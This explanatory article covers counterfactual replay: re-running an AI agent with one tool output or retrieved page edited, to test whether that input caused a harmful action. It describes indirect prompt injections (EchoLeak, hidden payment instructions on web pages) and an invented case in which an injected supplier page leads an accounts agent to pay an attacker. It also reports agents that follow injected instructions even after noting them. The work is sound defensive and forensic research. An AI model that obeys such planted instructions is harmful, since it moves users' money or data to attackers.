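# Counterfactual editing of tool outputs and retrieved content: testing whether an input caused an AI agent's harmful action

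## How outside content reaches an agent, and what the test does

Counterfactual editing is a way to investigate harm an AI agent has caused. The investigator takes the record of the harmful run, changes one thing the agent had read (a web page, an email, the response from a payment service), and runs the agent again from that point to see whether it still does the harmful thing. If the agent mostly stops doing it, the changed item probably played a part. If the agent keeps doing it, the agent did not need that item to cause harm.

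This operation can help establish what caused the harm after an incident, but researchers have built it for two other purposes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers it as a debugging tool for developers who want to know which step of a failed run to fix. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar operation as a live defence. Before a tool call takes effect, the system re-runs the agent with the outside text altered to remove most of its power to instruct the agent, and blocks the call if the agent does not make it again.

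### The loop and the context

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. At each step, the model reads all the text so far and chooses what to do next. It usually makes a tool call, which is a structured request for an outside program to do something, such as search the web or transfer money. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text the model reads at the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call.

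The model's context is everything it reads before a step. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer, whoever put the agent into use), the user's request, the agent's own earlier steps and all the tool outputs so far. Retrieved content, such as web pages, emails and documents that the agent looks up, usually enters the context as the output of a search or browsing tool.

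He and colleagues write this down compactly. Let T be the user's task, A the agent's actions and O the tool outputs. The context at step t is then

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

and the next action is a random draw that depends on it, Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ), where π is the model. Shah's version of the context also includes the system prompt and the descriptions of the available tools, and an investigator needs those too.

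An outsider who cannot change the model, the system prompt or the user's request can still influence the agent through O. The agent's actions are sampled, so the same context can lead to different actions, and a single re-run is weak evidence of whether an input caused an action.

A log of the run, if the deployer kept one, preserves some or all of this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a log can contain: instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, reads and writes to the agent's memory, messages between agents, and the final response. A particular log may not be complete enough to rebuild the run. The paper also distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it.

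### Three kinds of bad input

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in content the agent will read while doing its task. In He and colleagues' example, a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's unread messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. The injection can work because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The hidden text does not have to sound like an order. Another of their examples is worded as a company's routine "post-onboarding protocol", and it got past PromptArmor, an existing defence against injections.

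Production systems can be vulnerable to injection. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to a company's mail and files, leak confidential data to an outside server without a click from the user. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step. Microsoft fixed the flaw that May, before its disclosure in June, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The Spanish register entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

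On the open web, injections are widespread and mostly crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed injections, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and results from two scanners of internet-facing servers. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page that browsers never display. Thousands were attempts to protect a site's content from AI systems or to expose bots. Other injections are attempts to steal money. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a page, found by the security firm Forcepoint, that contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to pay. Google's security engineers do not expect to solve the problem permanently, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish,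 2026).

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions, by altering a page to state something false and leaving the agent to draw the conclusion. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology to 13 models, swapped fabricated entries into real search results, and counted how often the final answer recommended the attacker's product. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases, and invented evidence written as plain statements in the same hidden slots succeeded in 2.4%. Three fabricated sources that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8% of cases, and three that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%.

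These figures count recommendations, not payments, and the overall rate ranged from zero for the most robust model to 31.4% for the weakest. Investigators should still bear in mind that the passage that looks most like an attack may have had the least effect. The 0.3% rate isn't reassuring, because it describes fixed text that nobody had tuned to a particular target. When He and colleagues let an automated attacker refine its wording against existing defences that had done well on fixed attacks, it succeeded between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time.

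An agent can also receive wrong content when there is no attacker. An API (the interface through which one program requests data or services from another) can return a wrong response because of a bug, stale data or a mistake in its documentation. Silent failures, in which the call appears to succeed, are harder to handle than crashes and error messages. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports on as if they were the full set. In an example from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), an agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation misspells the name of one filter, so the API ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. Nobody can detect this fault by inspecting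 the response alone, because the count is correct for a different question.

Agents often fail to notice when a tool returns a faulty result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools of six models. The agents reacted as if something was wrong 91.3% of the time when the faulty tool gave an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it gave a wrong value in the proper format. Even the lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detect faults, because they also reported problems 26.8% of the time when there were none. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), the 14 models tested adopted corrupted results more than a third of the time on average for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search.

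### An invented payment

In an invented example, an employee asks an agent in a company's accounts department to pay a supplier's invoice, which lists the supplier's real account number. The agent opens the supplier's web page to confirm the details. An attacker has broken into that page and added text, invisible in a browser, that directs payment to a different account. The agent submits the new number to a payee-check API, an outside firm's service that should report whether an account belongs to the named payee. The API wrongly returns "verified". The company had allowed the agent to make payments without human approval, so the agent sends the money to the attacker.

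The case includes two of the three kinds of bad input, an injected instruction and a faulty API response. If the attacker had written only that the supplier's bank details had changed, the page would have contained a false statement and no instruction, and the loss could have been the same. Besides the attacker, the case involves the tool provider behind the payee check, the company that deployed the agent, and the developer that trained the model. How to divide liability among them is a separate question that can be answered only after the facts are established.

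The sequence of calls looks normal because the task was to make a payment and the agent used the tools it required. Only the account number changed. He et al. call this a data-flow attack. They consider it harder to stop than an attack that makes an agent use a tool it didn't need, because taking tools away from the agent does not help. It also poses a problem for investigators, since the log looks much like that of an honest payment.

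### What the transcript leaves open

The log of the invented run shows the page, then the check, then the payment. This order does not establish that the page caused the payment, because the agent had also read other things before it paid.

An agent can read malicious content without acting on it. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security firm Zscaler found a live attack in which a site posed as the home of a Python software library and carried hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested an agent with browsing and payment tools on 26 models. Four paid and 22 did not. If one of those 22 had later made a payment for an unrelated reason, its log would show the malicious page followed by a transfer, and a hurried reader would wrongly conclude that the page caused the transfer.

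In the invented case, the account number is better evidence than the order of events. If the attacker's number appears nowhere in the context except on the page, a careful reader can conclude that the digits came from the page without re-running the agent. The reader still cannot tell whether the agent would have paid if the payee check had returned "no match". And if the attacker had also sent an email containing the same number, the match would no longer show that the digits came from the page.

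The agent's own remarks do not settle whether the page caused the action. Khodayari and colleagues found six runs in which a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then followed it anyway, so a warning in the log does not rule out the page as the cause. Asking another model to read the transcript has not worked well so far either. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% at identifying the responsible step on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs. Newer models may well do better, and so might a patient human expert, but they would still have a record of only one run, and the question is what would have happened in a different one.

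### The test

The test produces that different run. It has four steps.

1. **Rebuild the context.** The investigator restores what the agent had in front of it at the chosen point, as the agent received it. Details of format matter here. In Khodayari and colleagues' experiments, which had models summarize pages containing injections, the models followed the injected text 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when they received its HTML. Some of that gap comes from models that failed outright on the longer HTML input, but an investigator who feeds in the wrong version of the page may be testing a different event.

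2. **Replace one input.** The investigator changes the item under suspicion and leaves everything else alone. In the invented case this could mean restoring the supplier's page to its state before the break-in, while the payee check goes on returning "verified" for whatever account it receives.

3. **Run the agent again, many times.** Each run is a draw from the model's possible actions, so what the investigator wants is a rate: how often the money goes to the attacker under the edited context. The payment tool has to be a stand-in that records the transfer without making one. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools for this reason and leave real tools with side effects out of scope.

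4. **Compare with replays in which nothing has changed.** These are the baseline replays, and skipping them is an easy way to go wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs with no fault in either agreed only 63.3% of the time. With that much natural variation, an edited replay that departs from the log proves nothing by itself. The edit has to change the rate of harm by more than the agent's ordinary inconsistency would.

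Chen and colleagues' search experiment has the same basic design. They ran every question with the fabricated results and again with clean ones, and measured how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's claim. But they knew exactly what the manipulation was because they chose it, whereas an investigator starts from a harm that has already happened, with several possible causes in the context.

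So the test usually has to run more than once. In the invented case, the investigator would restore the clean page and count the payments that still reach the attacker, then put the altered page back, change the payee check's response to "no match", and count again. If each edit stops most of the bad payments, those payments depended on both the altered page and the wrong response. If only the first does, the check had little effect on what the agent did, and a correct response from the API would not have prevented most of the losses.

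## What it means to say that an input caused an action

"The altered page caused the payment" can mean several things, and the same replays can support one meaning and count against another. The differences hardly matter if the agent always pays the attacker after reading the altered page and never otherwise, but they do matter in a less clear-cut version of the invented case. Suppose the attacker had also emailed the false account number to the company, and the agent read that email during the task. The agent pays the attacker eight times in ten with the altered page in its context, and one time in ten when the supplier's real page replaces it and the email is still there.

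### The run as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each event, in which each event depends on earlier events and on some random noise. Shah writes an agent's run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here sₖ is the context the agent decides from at step k, aₖ is its action, oₖ is the tool result, and y is a score for the outcome. In the invented case, y is 1 if the attacker gets the money and 0 if not. The action is a random draw from the model, which can be written as aₖ = f(sₖ, uₖ), where uₖ stands for the random numbers behind the draw. Once uₖ is fixed, the context fully determines the action. Tool results also have equations, which depend on the agent's call and the state of the outside world.

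The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard way to describe a change to one event in such a model. The operation do(oₖ = o′) replaces the equation that produced oₖ with the value o′ and leaves every other equation unchanged. Later contexts, actions and tool results then follow from the new value. In the invented case, oₖ is the text of the altered page and o′ is its text from before the break-in. Shah's software offers this operation and four others, which redraw an action, force a particular action, edit the history, or switch to a different model.

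Setting a value is different from finding it in old logs, because the investigator decides which page the agent gets and keeps the rest of the context the same. If the investigator instead searched the company's logs for runs in which the agent read a clean page, and compared how often money went astray, those runs would involve other invoices and suppliers. Attackers also choose their targets, so the two groups of runs might differ in other ways that affect payment.

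### Four questions about one payment

Let p₁ be the rate at which the agent pays the attacker when its context contains the altered page, and p₀ the rate when it contains the clean page. In the hard case, p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.1.

The page raised the probability of the payment by 70 percentage points, or a factor of eight. Replays measure this increase directly. A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), calls methods that measure this difference "intervention-based counterfactual attribution."

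The subtraction matters because p₀ isn't zero. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well one model can repair another agent's failed run by changing a single action. It measures the success rate after the repair and subtracts the success rate of a "placebo", in which the agent repeats its original action and continues. It also excludes any failed run that succeeds in more than 20% of placebo restarts. An investigator can use the same subtraction, but can't exclude a case because its outcome varies between restarts.

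A rise in probability describes what tends to happen across many runs. The company that lost the money has a narrower question: given that the page was altered and the payment went to the attacker, would the payment have gone elsewhere if the page had been clean? This is the question of necessity, and a cause that passes the test is a but-for cause. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that the answer is yes:

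PN = P(y would be 0 with the clean page | altered page, y = 1)

Sufficiency starts from a run in which nothing went wrong. The page was clean and the attacker got nothing; would the altered page have changed that? The probability of sufficiency (PS) is

PS = P(y would be 1 with the altered page | clean page, y = 0)

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) can differ widely. If an injection works one time in a hundred on an agent that would never otherwise pay the attacker, PN is 100%, because the injection was necessary whenever it worked, but PS is only 1%. If another agent always pays after reading the altered page but would pay nine times in ten because of the email alone, PS is 100%, because the altered page would turn every harmless run into a harmful one, but PN is only 10%. Tian and Pearl associate necessity with explaining a specific event and sufficiency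 with the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another. An investigator of a past loss therefore mostly wants PN, while an engineer deciding which pages to block mostly wants PS.

The last question is whether the agent would still have taken the harmful action in the logged run if only the page had been different and every random draw had come out the same. If the draws are known, the answer is yes or no rather than a rate.

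### Bounding the probability of necessity

Replays give p₁ and p₀, which do not fully determine PN. To see why, we can treat all the randomness in a run as one draw and sort the possible draws by what the agent would do with each version of the page. The table shows two ways of dividing up the draws in the hard case.

| What the agent would do on this draw | Share, division A | Share, division B |
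|---|---|---|
| Pay the attacker with either page | 10% | 0% |
| Pay the attacker only with the altered page | 70% | 80% |
| Pay the attacker only with the clean page | 0% | 10% |
| Pay the attacker with neither page | 20% | 10% |

In both divisions, the agent pays the attacker 80% of the time with the altered page and 10% of the time with the clean one, so no number of ordinary replays can tell the divisions apart. But PN is the share of draws where the agent pays only with the altered page, out of all draws where it pays with the altered page. That share is 70/80, or 87.5%, in division A and 100% in division B.

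Tian and Pearl prove that these extremes are the best possible bounds:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The lower bound is exact if the altered page never prevents a payment to the attacker that the agent would otherwise have made. This assumption is called monotonicity, and it sets the third row of the table to zero. Then

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the hard case this gives 87.5%. Under the same assumption PS is (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), or about 78%.

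Monotonicity is a less safe assumption for agents than it may look, because a clumsy injection can make an agent suspicious. An agent that would have believed the attacker's email might notice the hidden text on the page, distrust both, and stop. In that draw, the injected page prevents the loss of the money. Such draws push PN above the formula's value, so the formula understates how often the page was necessary for the harm. An underestimate is the better error for an investigator trying not to overclaim.

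The assumption matters more when the effect is small. If the altered page raised the rate only from 10% to 15%, the formula would give 33%, but without the assumption the bounds would run from 33% to 100%. If the input at least doubles the rate, the lower bound is at least 50%, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a more-than-doubled risk as a criterion of responsibility. Two rates are not enough when the harm comes in degrees, such as the amount of money lost. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives bounds for outcomes with several ordered levels.

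These calculations require p₁ and p₀ to describe the situation in which the harm occurred. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 in 1,000 patients who took the drug died, against 14 in 1,000 who did not, and the formula gives 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 takers died and 28 in 1,000 non-takers did. Combining the two sets of figures gives a PN of 100% for a man who chose the drug and died. Terminal patients had avoided the drug, so nobody who chose it would have died without it. The trial's rates did not apply to him because they came from a mixture of patients who would and would not have chosen the drug. An investigator who takes p₀ from a public benchmark, or from other companies' runs, risks the same mistake. Estimating the rates from replays of the logged context avoids it, as long as the rebuilt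 context is accurate.

### What the agent read and what was in the world

The altered page can affect the payment in more than one way. The agent may copy the account number from the page into the payment call. Before that, the page also led the agent to submit the attacker's number to the payee check, and the reply "verified" made payment more likely.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) defines the total effect as the effect through all routes, and the direct effect as what remains when everything in between is held fixed. His example is a dispute over whether an employer would have decided differently about an applicant of another sex with the same qualifications. This excludes any influence of sex on the qualifications themselves. An analyst can hold the intermediate events at chosen values (a controlled direct effect) or at the values they would naturally have had before the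 change (a natural direct effect).

Which effect an investigator measures depends on how much of the log stays in place. A fixed-history replay keeps the agent's earlier actions as logged and generates only its next step. If the later tool results also stay as logged, editing the page measures something close to a natural direct effect. Pearl points out that this effect is hard to measure in medicine because it would require observing the same patient both treated and untreated. A log already contains the intermediate values, although the agent's next step is still sampled anew.

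In the invented case, a fixed-history replay could be misleading. The clean page shows the supplier's real account number, but the context still contains the agent's own query about the attacker's number and the reply "verified". The agent may well pay the attacker anyway, and a careless investigator would conclude that the page did not cause the payment. In a run-forward replay, the agent makes every decision after the edit again. It would normally read the real number, check it and pay the supplier. The page can therefore have a small direct effect on the payment but a large total effect, and the company's loss depends on the total effect.

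The fixed-history form suits AttriGuard, the live defence by He and colleagues, because AttriGuard has to judge one proposed tool call, and two freely running copies of an agent diverge for harmless reasons. Shah's run-forward replays measure total effects. Shah notes that isolating a direct effect within them would require using the same random numbers in both branches, which is hard to arrange once the contexts differ.

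Even a total effect measures only the effect of the edit the investigator made. The operation do(oₖ = o′) changes what the agent read at one step and leaves the supplier's website as it was. If the agent opened the page again just before paying, it would still read the attacker's number. If the payee-check firm took its records from the same website, its "verified" result would also be caused by the break-in, and editing the agent's first reading wouldn't change it.

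If the break-in had never happened, all these places would differ. To represent this, the investigator has to change the state of the website in the causal model and let every tool result that depends on the site change too. A replay cannot show some consequences, such as whether an attacker who had failed to get into the site would have written a more persuasive email. The narrow edit is the right test of whether this reading steered the agent, but measuring the loss due to the attack requires the wider change.

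### The same run with the same random draws

An ordinary replay uses new random numbers, so it can show what the agent tends to do with the clean page, but not what it would have done in the original run. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction using Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association means finding patterns in data, intervention means changing something and observing the effects, and counterfactual reasoning means working out how a particular past event would have gone. Reading logs belongs to the first level, and replaying the run with the clean page belongs to the second.

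To reach the third level, an investigator has to know how the sampler turns random numbers into choices. One sampler could draw a number u between 0 and 1 and pay the attacker whenever u is below the payment rate for the page the agent reads. In the hard case, where that rate is 0.8 with the altered page and 0.1 with the clean one, the clean page would have prevented a logged payment with u = 0.5 but not one with u = 0.05. Another sampler could pay when u is below 0.8 with the altered page and when u is above 0.9 with the clean one. Its rates would be the same, but the clean page would have prevented every logged payment.

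The ambiguity grows with the number of possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities change from 25, 25, 30 and 20% to 0, 25, 25 and 50%. The second outcome was observed under the original probabilities. Under the new ones, the same random number can yield either the third or the fourth, depending only on the order in which the sampler places the outcomes on the line from 0 to 1.

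Research on language models has mostly settled on a method called Gumbel-max sampling. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The sampler gives each candidate token t a random number uᵢ(t) from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and picks the highest total:

tokenᵢ = argmax over t of [log pᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)]

This method picks each token with exactly the probability pᵢ(t) that the model gave it. For a counterfactual, the investigator keeps the same random numbers, changes the context, runs the model to get new probabilities, and again picks the token with the highest total.

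Oberst and Sontag show that this method has a property they call counterfactual stability, meaning that the original choice stands unless some alternative has become more likely relative to it. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. If the hard case were a single choice between paying the attacker and not paying, seven of every eight logged payments would disappear with the clean page and one would remain, which matches the 87.5%. An investigator with the saved random numbers could determine whether the logged payment would disappear or remain.

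Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory. Reusing the original seed isn't enough when the edited input has a different length. If nobody saved the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues show how to sample values consistent with the text the model produced. Many values usually fit, so the result is a range of possible runs. Both methods need the model's token probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues also warn that the stability guarantee can fail when the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, as is common.

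An agent's tools add randomness that its operator doesn't control. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) combine saved noise for the model with inferred noise for the environment. They tested this on an agent that configures a mobile network, changing the user's request and estimating what report the user would have received. A judge model found their estimate closer to the true alternative report than a fresh run was in 92 of 100 cases. They knew the true report because the "real" network was itself a simulation that they could run again with the same seed, an option few investigators of a payment will have.

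### When token-level counterfactuals mislead

Holding each token's noise fixed can preserve the token an agent chose but not the meaning of its action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. A token-level counterfactual makes "2" more likely because the agent chose "2" before, so it predicts boldness from an agent that had just been cautious.

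A related error can affect payment calls. The saved noise is tied to positions in the text, so if the clean page leads the agent to write an extra sentence before the call, noise that helped select a digit in the original run may help select a comma in the new one. The counterfactual is still mathematically well defined, but it has little to do with how the agent would have treated the payee.

Pona and colleagues instead work with an abstraction, a variable that records what an action means in its context. In the game it could be whether the agent is cautious or bold. Their method has three steps:

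1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning.
2. Use it to work out the likely meaning of the action in the changed situation.
3. Choose among the actions that fit that meaning, weighted by how likely the model is to take them.

The method needs only samples from the model, so it works through an ordinary API. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it kept the meaning of the original action more consistently than token-level methods. It was built to preserve that meaning, though, and the tests can't show that it recovers what the model would have done.

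For the invented payment, the natural abstraction is to describe the action by who receives the money. An investigator who assumes monotonicity at that level gets a 12.5% chance that the agent would have paid the attacker anyway. This is slightly above the 10% rate in fresh replays because the logged payment is weak evidence that this was one of the draws on which the agent trusts the attacker's number wherever it appears. The choice of abstraction is a judgement, and the investigator should make it before seeing the results.

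### Control effect

"Driven by the input" can also have a narrower meaning, that the input pushed the agent towards an action beyond supplying facts for the task. He and colleagues give this an exact definition. Let pₜ(c) be the probability that the agent makes tool call c in its actual context, and pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c) the probability in an idealized context where the tool outputs keep their task-relevant evidence but have lost any extra power to steer. The control effect is

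CEₜ(c) = log pₜ(c) − log pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c)

If removing that extra power cut the payment rate from 80% to 10%, the control effect would be log 8, or about 2.1 in natural logarithms. The control effect depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a page that raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.8% would have the same control effect while doing far less damage. If the agent would never have made the call in the idealized context, the control effect is infinite.

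Nobody can construct the idealized context exactly, because removing whatever made a particular call likely would require already knowing what that was, which is what the test is meant to measure. AttriGuard therefore weakens steering language in general, for example by having a model rewrite commands as neutral statements. Commercial APIs hide the probabilities, so AttriGuard re-runs the agent once instead of comparing them. If an agent still pays the attacker in one out of ten re-runs with the weakened text, a single check would miss about a tenth of its bad payments.

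The control effect and the probability of necessity use different comparisons, so one can be near zero while the other is high for the same page. Suppose the attacker had written only that the supplier's bank details had changed, with no instruction. A rewrite that preserves evidence would probably keep the false account number, so the agent would keep paying it and the control effect would be close to zero. Restoring the clean page would still stop most of the payments, so the probability of necessity would be high.

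## Rebuilding the context the agent acted from

The rates p₁ and p₀ describe the logged payment only if the replayed agent reads the same text as the original agent and its tools behave the same way. The investigator has to rebuild the text and the tool behavior from records, then run unedited replays to check how closely they match the original run.

### What the log has to contain

In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a recorder for multi-agent systems. For every model call, it saves the prompt and messages in order, the model configuration, the tool specifications, the expected response format and the response. For every tool call, it saves the tool name, arguments, result and some details of how the call ran. It also saves the order of events.

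A recorder that saves only the agent's steps, and not the full text of each model call, can miss some of what the model read. Some agents keep notes in a memory that carries over from earlier sessions. In long runs, the software around the model often replaces older steps with a summary to fit the context window. If the investigator restores all the original steps instead of the summary, the replayed agent reads more than the original agent did.

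Each gap in the log leaves a different question open. In the invented case, they would be these:

| Missing from the log | Question that nobody can then answer |
|---|---|
| Full tool outputs | What did the altered page contain when the agent read it? |
| System prompt | Did the company's own instructions tell the agent to take bank details from suppliers' websites? |
| Tool schemas (the names, descriptions and arguments of the available tools) | Could the agent have asked a human instead of paying? |
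| Memory | Had an earlier session already stored the attacker's account number? |
| Context summaries | Was the page's text still in the context when the agent paid, or only a paraphrase of it? |
| Model version | Would the model that made the payment make it again? |
| Sampling settings | How often would the agent have paid the attacker? |
| Random numbers behind the draws | Would this particular run have ended differently with the clean page? |

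A summary of a tool output can't replace the output itself. "The agent found the supplier's bank details" could describe either the clean page or the altered one. Some logs keep only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. An investigator can use the hash to check whether the page has changed since the incident, but can't recover the old page from it.

A log can also be complete but wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents that handled made-up compliance alerts and data errors. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest token. But the software had never sent that setting, so the models had run at the provider's default. The software had also rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs in cases where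 the agent's decision varied between runs, which are the cases where an investigator would most want to know what the agent had read.

Investigators can sometimes fill gaps from other evidence. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt users' files and software from incomplete logs of coding agents, restoring whatever text the log contained and supplying the rest from public sources or by inference. The logged tool calls were then repeated, and a judge model scored how well the new results matched the old ones. The mean score was 0.92 out of 1, and 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces were good enough to accept. That may be fine for building a benchmark, which was the paper's purpose. An investigator needs a more accurate reconstruction, because one wrong account number among hundreds of correct details could change the result while barely changing the average score. If the missing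 item is the suspect input itself, an inferred version only tests the investigator's guess.

### Why the same context can lead to a different action

Even with a perfect log, the agent may not repeat its action when rerun. The most obvious reason is that sampling is random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, although Shah notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

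Another reason is that computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider that hosts a model on its own machines usually processes requests from many customers in one batch. The size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so other customers' traffic can slightly shift the probabilities that an agent's next action depends on. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as a main reason hosted models give varying answers to identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that successive requests may go to different GPUs.

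*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several models and GPUs, and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. In the invented case, rounding would rarely change a digit while the agent copies an account number, but it could well affect which of two numbers the agent trusts.

Once two runs differ by one token, they tend to diverge further. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs of coding agents always diverged within the first 1% of the run. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. So repeating the whole task is a poor way to recreate an incident. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, from the start and with the same settings, and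 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

Someone who controls the machines can remove most of this variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes custom software that gives identical outputs whatever else is in the batch, and Shah found that a local model replays exactly when it uses a fixed seed and handles one request at a time. In a small comparison, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, 2026) reproduced all 34 model calls on a system they ran themselves. They reproduced none of four calls to a model hosted by a third party, despite sending identical requests with the same seed, but they couldn't tell whether the provider had used the seed.

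The provider can also change the model without changing its name. Luan and colleagues requested "deepseek-v4-flash" for all their experiments, and they point out that this name doesn't show which version answered. The documentation of *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, treats re-running a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. Providers also eventually withdraw models, and the investigator can then only give the same context to a different model, which may act differently.

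### Selective replay

An investigator can limit this variation by letting the agent make new decisions only after a chosen point. Luan and colleagues call this selective replay. The investigator restarts the original agent software with the original task. Whenever the software calls the model or a tool, SymTrace compares the request with the next one in the log. If they match, it returns the logged response without running the model or tool. Otherwise, the replay stops. When the replay reaches the chosen point, the investigator makes the change, and the model and tools run live from then on.

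Luan and colleagues changed a request to the model by adding advice on how to fix an error. To test the supplier's page, an investigator would return logged responses until the agent opens the page, substitute the clean version, and let the agent continue. This is a run-forward replay. A fixed-history replay also keeps the logged steps after the page, but every later request contains the clean page and so no longer matches the log. The software has to allow that difference but stop at any other.

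The investigator also has to check that the edit reaches the agent. In NovaFabric's experimental mode for counterfactual replays, the re-run agent receives a replaced model response, but replacing a tool result changes only the output file. An investigator who used this mode to swap in the clean page would find that it made no difference, because the agent would never have read it.

Luan and colleagues tested selective replay on 536 failed runs, three times each, and compared it with restarting from scratch. Selective replay reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for restarting. It reproduced the failure in all three attempts for 52.4% of runs, compared with 41.4% for restarting. A judge model decided whether two failures were the same. The researchers checked 72 of its judgments and confirmed five errors, all reproductions that the judge had missed.

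The restored part of the run matched the log exactly every time, so any variation came from what happened afterwards. In 71% of cases, the replay restored only two or three events before the agent went live, and its advantage over a fresh start was 9.8 percentage points. With nine or more restored events, the advantage rose to 25.7 points. Live tools also caused some of the variation. In one case, Wikipedia's API answered normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay.

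### Keeping side effects from recurring

Selective replay runs no tools before the edit, so it can't repeat their side effects. But the test environment will also lack the changes those tools originally made, because a logged response restores only what the agent read. Suppose the accounts agent had first registered the attacker as a new payee at the bank. The replay would return the logged message "payee created", but the test bank would have no such payee, and a later payment would fail for a reason unrelated to the page.

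Luan and colleagues give three conditions under which the live part of a replay is safe from this:

- The earlier steps made no lasting change that later steps need.
- The investigator resets the environment and can safely make the change again.
- The service can restore a saved checkpoint that includes the change.

They did not exclude runs that failed to meet these conditions, so some of the variation in their results may come from missing changes.

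After the edit, the agent may make calls that aren't in the log. With the clean page, it would probably submit the supplier's real account number to the payee check, but the log contains only the response for the attacker's number. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of responses is therefore not enough, and that an experiment needs an explicit rule for calls that don't match any in the log. The investigator could query the real service for the payee check, since it only looks something up. The stand-in for the payment tool has to give a plausible reply.

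Calls that do match can also cause problems. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. If the agent opened the supplier's page a second time, a store like that would return the stored copy of the altered page and undo the edit.

### When everything visible matches

A replay can reproduce every response the agent read in the log and still differ from the original run in ways that affect what happens next. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard could return to an earlier state after a mistake. They warn that two screens can look identical while a hidden configuration file differs. They therefore compared the screens and also carried out the remaining actions of the original run from the restored state, counting the restoration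 as successful only if the task was still completed correctly.

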